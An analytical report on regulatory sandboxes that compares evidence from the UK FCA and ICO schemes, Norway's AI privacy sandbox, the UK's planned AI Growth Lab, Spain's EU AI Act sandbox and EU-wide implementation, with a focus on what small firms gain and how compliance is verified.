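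According to the FCA's *Innovation Insights*, start-ups with fewer than ten staff made up 87% of the firms that applied in 2025 to the sandbox or its sister service, Innovation Pathways, which gives advice without a live test. AI featured in 31% of the applications. One participant, Count Finance, tested an app that gives fully automated financial advice, and another, Bourn AI, used generative AI and other tools to help assess small businesses for credit. But the sandbox took 14 firms in the latest year, fewer than the 20 organisations that the AI and Digital Hub helped in its only year.

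Testing in several countries at once was even harder. When an international network of regulators invited firms to apply for cross-border trials in 2020, thirty-eight applied, nine passed the assessment and two reached a live test (Allen, 2025, *Regulatory Sandboxes*).

### More money after entry

In *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024) examined whether the sandbox helped firms raise capital. They collected data on how much British fintech firms raised from each investor between the start of 2014 and mid-2019. They also recorded each firm's age, size, industry and location, and its chief executive's background.

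Comparing participants with all other firms would introduce selection bias, because the FCA picks firms that are ready to test. The economists therefore compared firms that entered at different times. Suppose firm A entered in 2016 and firm B in 2018. Both met the FCA's entry criteria, so B's fundraising in 2017 is a reasonable guide to how much A would have raised that year without the sandbox.

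Firms raised about 15% more capital after entering the sandbox. In a column for the economics website VoxEU, the economists put the increase at about $700,000 over the next eight quarters, mostly in the first year. A firm's chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose from 6.1% to 9.2%, reported in the published paper as "50% higher". If each quarter were independent, the chance of raising money at least once in two years would rise from about 40% to 54%. Participants were also more likely to survive and obtained more patents.

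This method accounts for differences in which firms get in, but not for when they enter. Firms apply when their products are nearly ready, and the FCA rejects those whose products aren't. That is also a natural time to approach investors, so some of the extra money might have come without the sandbox.

Cornelli and colleagues propose two reasons for the gain. The first is that the sandbox reduces investors' uncertainty. Investors know less about a start-up than its founders do, and may fear that its product will turn out to be illegal. If this explanation is right, the sandbox should help most where investors know least. Consistent with this, smaller and younger firms gained more, and participants attracted more first-time investors and a larger share of investors from abroad.

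The other explanation is that free help from a case officer lowers the cost of dealing with regulation. In support, *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (2020), the working-paper version, reports that firms gained less if their chief executive had a background in financial law. Managers new to regulation had more to learn from the case officer.

That finding matters for compliance because it suggests that a regulator's advice can partly replace expertise that a small firm lacks. Another possible explanation is that a chief executive who knows financial law already reassures investors, so the FCA's acceptance adds less reassurance. Allen, a law professor who is sceptical of sandboxes, notes that the economists did not rule out the possibility that acceptance works only as a "stamp of approval". In that case, a firm could raise more money without learning anything about the rules.

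### A second study finds no clear gain

Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, tried to separate any benefit of taking part in the sandbox from the effect of the FCA choosing good firms. They studied the first five cohorts and left out firms more than seven years old. For each remaining participant, they randomly picked one high-growth start-up that was in the same industry, was founded in the same year and had never been in the sandbox. This gave them 46 pairs with usable company accounts and 38 with usable fundraising data.

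In simplified form, their model was

outcome = a + b × (ever admitted) + c × (after entry) + other factors.

Each term in brackets is 1 if it is true of the firm at that time and 0 otherwise. The number b measures how participants differ from the matched firms, and c measures how participants change after they enter the sandbox. If the FCA only selects good firms, b will be positive and c will be zero.

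| | Matched firms | Participants before entry | Participants after entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarters in which the average firm raised money | 12.8% | 19.6% | 16.2% |
| Average number of employees | 10.6 | 18.9 | 25.3 |

Participants had more staff than the matched firms and raised money more often, which suggests the sandbox attracts or selects stronger firms. But the two groups had similar assets, so the evidence is mixed. After entry, participants were no more likely to raise money, and their growth in staff was too small to distinguish from chance. Hellmann and colleagues conclude that screening matters more than any momentum a firm gains from taking part.

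The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Hellmann and colleagues estimate that entering the sandbox lowered the chance of raising money in a given quarter by 1.4 percentage points. But they had only 38 pairs, and their figures imply a margin of error of about seven points either way, so the true effect could be anywhere from about −8 to +6 points. The gain of about three points that Cornelli and colleagues found is well within that range, so the smaller study could easily have missed a gain of that size.

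The studies also used different samples and models. Cornelli and colleagues let the effect of entry vary with a firm's characteristics, whereas Hellmann and colleagues estimated a single effect for all firms. The choice of comparison firms probably explains less of the disagreement, because Hellmann and colleagues still found no gain when they compared firms that had entered the sandbox only with firms that would enter later.

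Running both models on the same data from all 202 or more accepted firms would show how much of the difference comes from sample size and method, but not whether firms enter just as they are about to raise money anyway. To test that, researchers need data on firms the FCA turned down, particularly those that were equally ready when they applied and narrowly missed a place. The FCA should have records of about 600 unsuccessful applications. If more firms pass the five tests than the FCA can supervise, it could choose among them by lottery, which would allow an even better comparison.

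The FCA has published one comparison of sandbox firms with refused applicants, in *The Impact and Effectiveness of Innovate* (2019), an evaluation of its own innovation services. After about two years, 76% of the first cohort were still active, compared with 57% of refused applicants. But the FCA had refused firms for reasons such as not being ready, which could also make them more likely to fail. With 24 firms accepted and 45 refused, the gap could also be due to chance.

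Comparing sandbox firms with those in Innovation Pathways could help separate the value of the FCA's advice from the value of appearing to have its approval. The FCA does not publish the names of firms it advises through Innovation Pathways, but it lists sandbox firms once their tests begin. If both groups raised more money, advice would be the likelier cause, but if only the sandbox firms did, the likelier cause would be publicity or the live test. The comparison would be imperfect because firms can tell investors that the FCA advised them.

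### What firms learned inside

Interviews give a better idea of how the sandbox might affect compliance. For *Regulator Reputation and Stakeholder Participation* (2021), Fahy interviewed senior managers at 21 fintech firms and collected questionnaires from 36. Firms' main reasons for applying included making sure they complied with the rules and improving their reputation. *Regulatory sandboxes and innovation in practice* (2022), a draft chapter of Fahy's dissertation, reports that 15 of the 21 firms had taken part in the sandbox. About a third of questionnaire respondents had wanted to apply to make sure they were within the law, twice as many as had wanted cheaper, easier or quicker authorisation.

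Some firms had expected to test freely and were surprised that they still needed authorisation. The FCA rarely compromised on its rules, and several managers thought the sandbox was no faster or easier than the normal route.

Several firms redesigned their product before launch after FCA staff told them it would trigger complicated requirements. One founder's application described the company's product incorrectly, as a type the founder later realised the FCA would have refused to consider. Discovering such a mistake after months of work is expensive for a small firm. A redesign may remove a real danger to customers or just move the product into a category with lighter rules, and the interviews cannot show which happened more often.

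FCA staff rarely told firms exactly how to comply. Firms proposed an interpretation of the rules, and staff gave broad guidance on whether they could proceed or needed to reconsider. Proposing an interpretation takes legal skill, and some refused applicants told Fahy that they could not yet explain the legal issues their product raised or afford a lawyer to do it. Managers who know little about regulation may therefore have the most difficulty getting into the sandbox, even though they may gain the most from it. The AI and Digital Hub had a similar problem with applicants who did not know what to ask.

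The quality of the help also depended on who gave it. Some managers reported that more junior officers had replaced the experienced ones who staffed the early cohorts. The newer officers knew less law and had less authority to make decisions. The FCA has since changed how it assigns staff. FF News' *Support for Innovative Products and New Firms* reports that under the FCA's 2025/26 work programme, each sandbox firm would get an authorisation case officer from the start.

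Firms trusted the innovation team more than the rest of the FCA, and they thought enforcement staff were much less open to new ideas. Even after working with the sandbox team, some former participants were nervous about going back to the FCA with questions about new products. They worried about the consequences of asking, as did some of the small British businesses that avoided the data protection regulator.

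The interviews also support the idea that the sandbox acts as a stamp of approval. Case officers sometimes reassured a bank or an insurer that the FCA was content with a test, and one insurer agreed to go ahead after meeting the FCA. For some firms, acceptance alone made others take them seriously, before they had tested anything.

### No published evidence on compliance

Funding, survival, patents and credibility do not show whether a firm complies with the rules. If the sandbox brings more money to a lender that misleads its borrowers, it may help that lender reach and harm more people.

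In its 2019 evaluation, the FCA suggested that its support might encourage firms to be more open with the regulator and treat customers fairly, but said it lacked "sufficient evidence" to claim that this was happening. It added that it might in future monitor complaints, breaches of conduct rules and business failures. More than seven years later, no study of breaches, complaints or consumer harm among sandbox firms appears to be public. Allen finds that evidence from the sandbox's first decade covers the benefits to participating firms but does not show whether anyone else gained.

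The FCA reported in 2017 that every test had followed the FCA's standard safeguards. It also reported that most firms with a restricted authorisation went on to get a full one, which required them to satisfy the FCA that they had enough money and competence, among other things. These are real checks, but they cover only a short, closely supervised trial and the point at which a firm enters the market, when it has strong reasons to behave well.

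The closest thing to a later inspection was a review of two firms helped by the FCA's Advice Unit, which supports developers of automated financial advice. As part of its ordinary supervision, the FCA read a sample of their software's recommendations and checked whether the firms made the required disclosures. It praised how they screened out customers the service did not suit and how they considered vulnerable people, but found weaknesses in how they applied the rules on disclosing costs and in the clarity of their reports to customers. With only two firms and no comparison group, the review cannot show whether the help worked, but it does show that the FCA can check this kind of product.

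It could do the same for sandbox firms by comparing them with similar firms that were authorised in the same year but had not used the sandbox. Complaints per thousand customers would be easy to measure, although many of these firms have so few customers that one or two complaints could change the result. Breaches would be harder to compare, because a regulator that knows a firm well may find more of them. To avoid that bias, reviewers who did not know which firms had been in the sandbox could examine a random sample of each group's customer files.

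### An unfair advantage?

A firm outside the sandbox may have to compete with one that gets free advice from its regulator. Knight and Mitchell argue in *The Sandbox Paradox* that this problem is inherent in sandboxes, because a sandbox must lower participants' regulatory costs to be useful, but the government may then be favouring them over their rivals.

Advice, speed and reputation probably give firms in the FCA's sandbox more of an advantage than relief from the rules, since Fahy's interviewees found so little relief. The FCA decided authorisation applications from insurance intermediaries and payments firms in the sandbox in about 60% of the usual time, though that figure comes from small samples and excludes the weeks of help firms received before applying. Participants can also tell investors that they are in the FCA's sandbox, which gives them an advantage over rivals outside it.

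The sandbox may also benefit participants' rivals. Hellmann and colleagues counted high-growth companies outside the sandbox in each participant's industry. When more firms from an industry entered the sandbox, more new companies started in that industry two to three quarters later, and more of its existing companies raised money after a year. Imitation could explain this. Hellmann and colleagues give the example of an early crowdfunding platform, which agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes. Later platforms could expect the FCA to accept the same method, so they had one less legal question to pay for.

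This only partly answers the objection. The researchers looked at up to four quarters before and after each entry, and with so many estimates, one of the links could be due to chance. Participants may also have come from industries that were about to grow anyway. Even if the sandbox caused the growth, it may not have helped the firms that the FCA turned away. A refused applicant might have faced both a favoured competitor and several new ones.

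Cornelli and colleagues also recognised in their column that the sandbox could create an uneven playing field, and suggested that sharing information would help. The FCA has already turned some of its Advice Unit's informal steers into general guidance, and *Innovation Insights* summarises the questions that firms ask most often. But firms whose tests fail do not have to explain publicly what went wrong, so only they and the FCA learn from it. If the FCA published the conditions and results of each test, other small firms could use the legal answers without needing a place in the sandbox. Participants would still have the advantage of being associated with the regulator.

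## Data protection sandboxes in Britain and Norway

The FCA's sandbox can lead to a licence, but firms don't need a licence to use personal data as long as they follow the rules. A data protection sandbox therefore mainly offers advice during design and a written conclusion at the end, and the regulator usually doesn't relax any rules. However, these sandboxes publish accounts of what participants had misunderstood and what they changed, which are better evidence about compliance than fundraising figures.

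### Comfort from enforcement

The ICO opened its sandbox, a free service, in March 2019 and accepted ten of the first 65 applicants, according to the ICO's *Regulatory Sandbox beta review* (2021). Applicants had to show that they used personal data in a new way, that the public would benefit and that the law on their project was unclear.

Participants received a statement of "comfort from enforcement". In its guide for applicants, the ICO promised that it would not immediately take regulatory action against a firm that accidentally broke data protection law while developing its product in the sandbox, as long as the firm kept cooperating. Firms still had to report serious breaches of personal data within 72 hours, but the ICO was "very unlikely" to take enforcement action over a breach if the firm had kept to its terms of entry.

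This partly addressed the fear that kept some small businesses from calling the ICO. The sandbox team did not look for faults elsewhere in the company, and confidentiality rules limited what it could pass to other ICO staff. However, it would tell a firm to report in the usual way any reportable breach it happened to notice outside the project, and the comfort it offered did not amount to immunity.

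### Who took part

The ICO did not publish participants' sizes, but its descriptions allow a rough count. The first two columns below draw on the 2021 review and the ICO's *Regulatory Sandbox Insights Report 2024*. The third draws on two ICO web pages that list new entrants, *Latest news* and *Current projects*.

| | First group, 2019 to 2021 | Projects in the 2024 report | Later entrants, to February 2026 |
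|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that may be small | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Large companies, or groups that include them | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Public bodies | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Charities and other non-profits | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 14 | 11 |

At most 16 of the 35 projects came from small companies, and the sandbox took only about five projects a year in total. The large participants included the drug company Novartis; Heathrow Airport, which wanted to use facial recognition at check-in and boarding; and Meta, which was researching a way to measure advertising while protecting users' privacy. All three could have paid for advice, but the ICO chose projects partly for their public benefit. A fault in an airport's cameras or a police database can affect far more people than one in a start-up's app.

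Small firms can also learn from other organisations' projects, because the ICO publishes the exit reports. Working with Yoti, whose software estimates people's ages, led the ICO to revise its guidance on when biometric data, such as a face scan, counts as specially protected.

The process was slow. For eight projects with clear dates, the exit report was published 14 to 24 months after the participant joined. Meta's was the quickest. The Cancer Awareness Trust, a charity building an online guide to cancer that uses AI, joined in April 2024, and the ICO's *Regulatory Sandbox Final Report* (2026) on its project is dated March 2026. Participants got advice along the way, so they did not wait that long for every answer. But a start-up that needed a written conclusion to show customers would have waited much longer than even the AI and Digital Hub's three to six months.

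### Elementary errors

The ICO chose participants for their difficult legal questions, but many of their mistakes were basic. Some of the first ten participants had encrypted or scrambled personal data and assumed this made it anonymous and so exempt from data protection law. The ICO explained that data remains personal if the organisation keeps the key, or if somebody could identify people by combining it with other data.

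Other participants could not tell which partner in a project was the controller and which was a processor. The controller decides why and how to use the data and so carries most of the duties, while a processor acts on the controller's behalf. Participants also had trouble separating risks to their own organisation from risks to the people whose data they held. The impact assessment that the law requires for high-risk projects is about the risks to those people.

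The 2024 report describes similar errors. Our Future Health, a very large medical research programme, planned to rely on its volunteers' consent as its legal ground for collecting and storing their data. But it could not remove a volunteer's data from research already carried out, so nobody could have fully withdrawn consent, which might have made that consent invalid. After talking to the ICO, it chose different legal grounds.

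The Betting and Gaming Council, a gambling industry body, was developing a system for operators to warn each other about customers with a gambling problem. The shared details were ordinary, such as names and dates of birth, but the ICO helped the council establish that a person's presence in the system revealed a health problem. The operators therefore needed the stronger legal justification that health data requires.

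Neither organisation was a tiny start-up, so inexperience with data protection is not confined to small firms.

### A start-up from entry to exit

Good With, a small British start-up, was building an app to give people aged 18 to 24 fairer access to financial products. The app's AI would help produce a "financial readiness score" from a user's chatbot conversations, bank data and progress through a course about money. The company had joined the sandbox by November 2021.

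A firm applying to the ICO's sandbox first submits an expression of interest and then a full application. Once it has accepted the terms, it meets a member of the sandbox team to discuss its product, its knowledge of the law and where it needs help. The firm and the ICO then have up to four weeks to agree a plan.

One of Good With's problems was that users would not expect their progress through a course to affect their access to financial products. Users who didn't know about this effect could not make an informed choice about taking the course. The ICO advised the company to explain how it used their data at the points in the app where they made such choices, rather than only in a single privacy notice.

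The chatbot raised a harder problem because users could type anything into it. A user might mention depression or a disability, which Good With neither needed nor wanted to know. The company planned to use software to remove such details automatically, but the software would have to collect them first, and in law that counts as processing sensitive data. The ICO therefore told Good With that it needed a legal justification in advance, and that it should tell users what to type, what to leave out and what the software would remove.

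The hiring-software company would face the same problem with CVs, since some applicants mention an illness to explain a gap in their employment. The rules on health data would still apply even if the company deleted the mention of illness as soon as the CV arrived.

Good With's project ended with a published exit report, and the ICO shared with its own staff what it had learned about unrequested sensitive data. The advice was specific and corrected an error that a careful founder could easily make. The 2024 report does not record whether the finished app contained the notices or whether young users understood them.

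### What participants took away

Some participants also left with an opinion on whether their product was lawful. For example, the ICO concluded that the start-up FutureFlow's platform for detecting financial crime appeared likely to process transaction data securely and without breaching data protection law. It limited this opinion to the platform it had considered and the information it had seen.

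In its 2021 review, the ICO wrote that the opinion had helped FutureFlow develop partnerships. It added that partners can be confident that FutureFlow's operating model "is compliant", a firmer statement than the original conclusion. The ICO barred participants from promoting a product as "ICO-approved", but a potential partner could easily have read the review's wording as approval.

Participants liked the service. Those in the 2024 report gave the team an average of 9.1 out of 10 during the application stage and 9.7 while they were agreeing their plans, though they gave both scores before receiving most of the advice. Eight of the 14 answered a survey after their projects. All eight agreed that they better understood what their product needed to comply, and nearly all reported significant savings. Two estimated that they had saved £100,000 to £499,999, and another two £20,000 to £49,999.

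The ICO called this feedback "a strong indicator" that the sandbox was improving participants' data protection practices. The evidence is weak, because the eight who responded were judging themselves and the other six did not answer.

The design changes the ICO describes are better evidence. FlyingBinary was building an online service for patients with conditions such as eating disorders. It had planned to make sharing data with a clinician compulsory in acute cases, but after discussions with the ICO it redesigned the service so that all sharing would be off by default. Thames Valley Police reduced the amount of personal data it planned to use in a project on the causes of serious violence. Both organisations made these changes at the planning stage, when changes are easiest to make.

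The ICO wrote these reviews of its own work, however, and neither reports a later inspection of the finished products. For example, the ICO could have checked whether the first ten participants completed better impact assessments than whichever of the 55 other applicants went ahead without its advice.

### Norway's sandbox for AI

The ICO credits its sandbox with helping to inspire others in France and Norway. Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, has run one specifically for AI and privacy since about 2020. Like the ICO, it gives selected organisations free advice and publishes an exit report, without exempting them from the law.

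Secure Practice, a small company that sells cybersecurity training, was an early participant. It wanted to use AI to profile employees by the security risk they might pose, so that each would get suitable training. An employer could have used the same profiles to monitor or penalise staff. In its exit report, Datatilsynet concluded that such a service could be lawful, and treated keeping individual profiles away from the employer as an important safeguard. Secure Practice could build that separation into the product before selling it. If it had discovered the problem after employers began using the profiles, it would have had to remove a feature they had paid for.

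### Suspending the rules

Advice cannot make a prohibited product legal. The ICO (2026) told ministers in January that data protection rules prevented some real-world tests of new technology, and that it had secured government funding to study a sandbox with temporary exemptions. The study included research on the scheme's economic impact and likely demand, and a citizens' jury.

The ICO published its conclusions on 30 July 2026. It found the scheme feasible only with an act of Parliament and safeguards for people's rights and the regulator's independence, according to MLex's *Sandbox to test AI uses is only feasible with new legislation* (2026). Independence matters because the ICO would be supervising firms allowed to depart from the law it enforces. If ministers could choose which firms took part or which rules were suspended, the ICO might find it hard to stop a test that the government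 wanted to succeed.

Demand for the scheme looked low. *UK data-law exemptions for AI could bring significant benefits, regulator says* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the ICO estimated about 36 organisations could use it through 2040. If the scheme opened in 2028, that would be fewer than three a year, compared with about five a year in the existing sandbox. The ICO still expected that the impact could be "significant". With so few participants, that would depend on a few valuable products or on lessons that others could use.

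Participants' errors in the existing sandbox suggest one reason for the low figure. Good With and Our Future Health needed somebody to explain how to comply with the law, rather than an exemption from it. This is only partial evidence, since firms with plainly illegal products had little reason to apply to a sandbox that could not change the rules.

The ICO also promised to make its existing sandbox faster and to give participants clearer conclusions, according to UKTN's *ICO explores new data protection sandbox*. These changes would probably help most small firms more than the exemptions would, and the ICO can make them without waiting for Parliament.

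### The AI Growth Lab and the Regulating for Growth Bill

The ICO meant its study to inform two government plans. The first is the AI Growth Lab, a proposed sandbox in which several regulators would jointly supervise tests of AI products under modified rules. The government announced a public call for views on it in *New blueprint for AI regulation could speed up planning approvals*. The second is the Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let the government temporarily change or suspend legislation for approved businesses, in AI and in other fields such as medicines and autonomous shipping.

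The government's guide for businesses, *Regulatory sandboxes: what businesses can expect*, sets out the intended steps. Someone identifies a law that blocks a useful product, and the government legislates for a sandbox. Firms of any size can then apply, agree the scope and safeguards, and test the product in the live market for a limited time. If the test goes well, the government can seek to make the change permanent for everyone.

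That last step could give small firms outside the sandbox the same freedom as those inside it. It also gives ministers a great deal of power. In Long Finance's *The Regulating For Growth Bill*, Chris Carr likens the plan to "the mother of all Henry VIII powers". Henry VIII powers let ministers amend acts of Parliament with much less scrutiny than a new act would receive. Carr supports the plan, arguing that ordinary lawmaking cannot keep up with technology.

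Others want firmer limits. In a House of Lords exchange in March 2026, the Liberal Democrat peer Earl Russell asked whether safety obligations would be among the rules that the Growth Lab could never modify (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The minister, Baroness Lloyd, replied that the lab would have safeguards. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Bill would also strengthen regulators' duty to consider economic growth, without undermining their core objectives. A regulator under that duty may find it harder to refuse or halt a test.

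The estimate of 36 organisations covers only data protection, not demand for the whole Growth Lab. An AI product might instead need relief from medical or transport rules. The lab could also help with questions that involve more than one regulator, which the ICO found existing sandboxes handle poorly. But if few firms need exemptions from data protection law, the lab may be most useful to small AI developers for its joint advice, which regulators can give under existing law.

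Temporary exemptions also do little to teach firms how to comply with the normal rules. Suppose a start-up tests a product for a year while one rule is suspended, and the government then decides to keep the rule. The start-up must redesign or withdraw the product, perhaps after spending most of its money on a version it can no longer sell.

The sandbox powers do not yet exist. The government's list of planned legislation in May 2026 included the Bill (UK Parliament, 2026). On 7 September the chancellor, John Healey, promised that the powers would be ready to use in 2027, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026). Even then, according to the government's guide, ministers would have to legislate for each sandbox before firms could apply to it.

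## Spain's AI sandbox and the slow start elsewhere in the EU

Britain has yet to pass the law it needs for its AI Growth Lab, but the EU's AI Act already obliges every member state to run an AI sandbox or share one with other states. Spain's sandbox, the first, admitted 12 high-risk systems in 2025 and closed in June 2026. Its work produced 16 guides that any firm can read. Most other governments had announced no plans by August 2025. They now have until 2 August 2027 to comply, four months before the duties for hiring tools begin.

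### What a firm gets under the AI Act

Articles 57 to 59 of the Act govern the sandboxes, which are for products not yet on the market. Joining is voluntary, and products need not be high-risk (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *Testbed Europe*, 2026). SMEs that meet the entry criteria have priority and pay nothing unless their project causes exceptional costs, which the authority must warn them about in advance.

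Authorities cannot fine a participant under the Act if it keeps to the agreed plan and follows their guidance in good faith. If an authority tells the hiring-software company that its logs are detailed enough and a court later disagrees, the company pays no fine but may have to change the logs. Real applicants whom the tool wrongly rejected during a test can still sue for damages. The Act does not specify whether the protection from fines continues after a firm leaves the sandbox and starts selling.

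Article 59 lets sandbox participants developing certain AI systems in the public interest reuse personal data collected for another purpose, which would often be unlawful otherwise. In its *Formal comments on the draft Commission Implementing Regulation* (2026), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, asked the Commission to make clear that other participants still need a legal basis. A commercial hiring tool would probably not qualify, so joining a sandbox would not entitle the company to train its model on old CVs.

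When a project ends, the authority gives the firm written proof of what it completed and an exit report on the results and lessons. The firm can use both as evidence in a conformity assessment, the check before sale that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. For some products, including many medical devices, an independent organisation called a notified body carries out this check. Notified bodies, and the inspectors who check products already on sale, must count the sandbox documents in the firm's favour and speed up the assessment "to a reasonable extent". For example, if a sandbox has already examined how a developer chose the training data for a diagnostic tool, the notified body could rely on that record and spend its time on other requirements.

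An authority may also reach a different view of a firm's compliance after the firm leaves a sandbox, because leaving one creates no presumption of conformity. A firm that follows a harmonised standard does get that presumption, so authorities assume it meets the requirements the standard covers unless they find evidence that it doesn't.

The hiring-software company assesses its own product, so there is no notified body whose review the exit report could speed up. The company would mainly use the report to reassure an inspector or a cautious customer. Even then, the sandbox documents may not show that the product complies. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), a draft of common rules for the sandboxes, required the written proof to state the activities carried out, the legal requirements the authority evaluated, and whether the project was completed, but not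 whether the product met those requirements.

### Spain's 12 systems

The Spanish government approved the decree for its sandbox in November 2023, while EU legislators were still negotiating the AI Act (ESMARTCITY, 2023). According to the legal publisher Civil-Mercantil, the government wanted to learn how firms could meet the proposed requirements for high-risk AI systems and to write guides based on what it learned, especially for small and medium-sized firms.

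Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation (2024) took applications for its AI sandbox from 23 December 2024 to 23 January 2025. It limited the sandbox to 12 high-risk systems, chosen against set criteria, according to *Nota informativa IA Sandbox 2024* (2024), a briefing by the law firm ECIJA. The ministry received 44 applications and accepted 27% of them, about the same share as in the FCA's sandbox. One successful applicant, Made of Genes, combines clinical, laboratory and genetic data to estimate a person's risk of conditions such as diabetes and obesity.

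Most participants seem to have been small. Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation (2025) expected up to 18 SMEs and six start-ups at the first meeting in April 2025, including one French organisation. That is twice as many firms as systems, so some systems presumably came from partnerships. However, these figures may not describe the participants, because the English version of the ministry's closing announcement gives them as figures for the 44 applications instead.

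The same announcement, *Government successfully concludes Europe's first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026), describes three phases of work. Participants first received training and advice on their legal obligations. They then analysed and adapted their systems, and finally had their compliance with the Act verified, a step the British schemes mostly lacked. The hiring-software company would have learned in the first phase that it was a provider, found and filled the gaps in its documents and testing in the second, and had the result checked in the third.

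Eleven of the 12 systems finished the programme, and their teams received diplomas on 12 June 2026, according to Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation (2026). The ministry does not appear to have published a final report on what the verification found, why one system did not finish, or what the whole scheme cost. Participants do not seem to have published detailed accounts either. The diplomas do not establish how many requirements the systems met.

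The ministry could publish the number of requirements each system failed at the start and end of the sandbox, without naming anyone. That would measure the sandbox's effect better than a satisfaction survey. Once the high-risk duties apply, inspectors could also compare the participants with the companies behind the 32 unsuccessful applications. The groups are small, and the ministry may have chosen the stronger applicants, so only a large difference would be good evidence that the sandbox helped.

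### Sixteen guides for everyone else

Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, published its 16 guides in December 2025, while the sandbox was still running. AESIA (2025) describes them all as the result of the sandbox's work and experience. The first two are introductions and the next 13 are technical. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026), which compiled the guides in English, lists topics including risk management, data governance, human oversight, logging and incident reporting. The last guide explains checklists that a firm can use to assess its own compliance, find gaps and plan how to close them.

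These guides appeared five months before the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification. They help a firm comply once it knows that its product is high-risk. The hiring-software company could start its quality management system from the relevant guide and checklist rather than from the law's bare list of 13 elements.

The guides are not binding on anyone, including inspectors in other countries. AESIA presents them as a stopgap until harmonised standards arrive and planned to revise them after the Digital Omnibus, so a firm that followed the first version may have to redo some of its work. Inside Privacy's *Spain Issues Guidance Under the EU AI Act* noted that they were at first available only in Spanish. AESIA does not appear to have published how many firms use them. Even so, most of Spain's effect on compliance will probably come through the guides, because any number of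 firms can use them, while the sandbox had room for only 12 systems.

### The other 26 member states

In August 2025 Spain had the only AI Act sandbox in operation, according to *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a note by Marcelin for the European Parliament's research service. Five other member states were setting theirs up, four had said they intended to, and 16 had not announced any plans. Marcelin took these figures from the legal scholar Deirdre Ahern. They add up to 26, so one of the EU's 27 member states is unaccounted for.

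No complete count of AI sandboxes in the EU for late 2026 seems to be public. More member states have probably begun preparing them, but the only one known to have been running in August 2025 has since closed. Spain described its invitation to firms as the first, and it is unclear whether it has issued a second.

Spain took 17 months to get from its decree to its first meeting with participants. A state that started from nothing in December 2026 and took as long would open its sandbox in May 2028, nine months after the new deadline. It could move faster than Spain, which had to wait for the EU to finish the Act, and it can copy Spain's guides.

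Governments also had to plan their sandboxes without common rules. The Commission published draft rules in December 2025 and adopted the final version on 10 November 2026, three months after the original August 2026 deadline for opening the sandboxes. Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), a Norwegian page on the new regulation, reproduces its preamble.

The amended Act also lets the AI Office set up an EU-level sandbox, which the Commission's proposal had planned for 2028. It would cover only AI systems that the Office supervises, so it would exclude the hiring-software company and most other small firms that build on somebody else's model.

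On 4 December 2026 the Council announced agreement on a recommendation for sandboxes in all fields. According to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026), the Council asks governments to set clear conditions on participation, liability, confidentiality and how products can reach the market afterwards. It also encourages cross-border tests and joint guidance on evaluating sandboxes. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, argued that the Commission's proposal for this recommendation could simplify regulation from the bottom up. But the recommendation is not binding and creates no additional sandbox places for small AI firms.

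### Capacity, coordination and attractiveness

In *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, Ahern (2025) identifies three problems: governments may not be able to build enough capacity, national sandboxes may interpret the law differently, and providers may not want to join. The Commission's common rules address all three, with varying success.

Building capacity is difficult because one authority may have to advise firms, supervise their tests and enforce the law, on subjects ranging from product safety to discrimination. Ahern counts 19 member states with fintech sandboxes, but a financial regulator's experience is of limited use for medical software. In *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes*, Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) argue that a regulator can give legal guidance without technical experts, but needs them, on staff or under contract, if it also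 tests systems for accuracy, bias or security.

The common rules let states share a sandbox, which should help small countries most, and focus on selected sectors. They also let an authority consider its own resources when deciding how many firms to accept. That is realistic, but the Act says sandboxes should "keep up with the demand for participation". A government could now meet the requirement to have a sandbox while offering very few places.

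The final rules are firmer on coordination than the draft. Under the draft, authorities were to take common templates into account. Under the final preamble, they should apply the templates and depart from them only where strictly necessary. This should spare a firm from learning 27 application procedures, but the templates won't by themselves produce consistent advice, because two authorities can use the same template and still interpret the law differently. Published exit reports would reveal such differences, but under the draft an authority could publish a full report only if the participant agreed.

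Third, firms may see little reason to join a sandbox. Ahern points to worries about confidentiality and the lack of relief from the rules or a presumption of conformity. A firm that wants certainty may prefer to wait for a harmonised standard.

The draft gave firms some reason to worry about confidentiality. It required participants to mark any parts of their sandbox plan that might be confidential, and presumed that the rest could be disclosed. A founder without a lawyer could easily overlook something. The draft also required the sandbox authority to give market inspectors more information about a participant's system if they asked. A firm that revealed a weakness to its advisers therefore could not assume that they would keep it private, and some small British firms had the same fear about calling the ICO.

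Sources disagree on whether sandbox participants get any relief from the rules. Ahern says they do not and treats this as a drawback, while Buscemi and colleagues think authorities may sometimes let participants meet duties such as documentation in stages. The disagreement matters mostly for tests in real-world conditions because, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog explains, the Act generally does not apply to other research and testing before a product goes on the market.

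One change probably helps start-ups. The draft told authorities to consider a project's "economic viability", which a young company with no revenue would have had trouble showing. The EDPS objected that authorities might find this impossible to judge and that the Act contained no such test. The final preamble mentions a project's maturity but not its viability, which suggests the Commission dropped the criterion.

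### Would firms choose the most lenient sandbox?

Ahern warns that firms may engage in "sandbox arbitrage", choosing the country whose sandbox suits them best. The common rules are meant to ensure that authorities recognise one another's results, so an easy examination in one country could help a product enter the market in all 27 member states. Governments have a motive to offer easy examinations, because they hope that an early sandbox will attract AI companies.

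The gains from a lenient sandbox look modest for a small firm, though. Even with an exit report, an inspector in another country can still test the product and order changes. A lenient authority's guidance could protect the firm from fines, if that protection lasts after the project ends. But the hiring-software company's maximum fine for most breaches is only €60,000, which hardly justifies joining a sandbox in another country and working in another language. A large company has more to gain, since its fine could exceed €15 million, but it gets no priority for a sandbox place and may have to pay for one.

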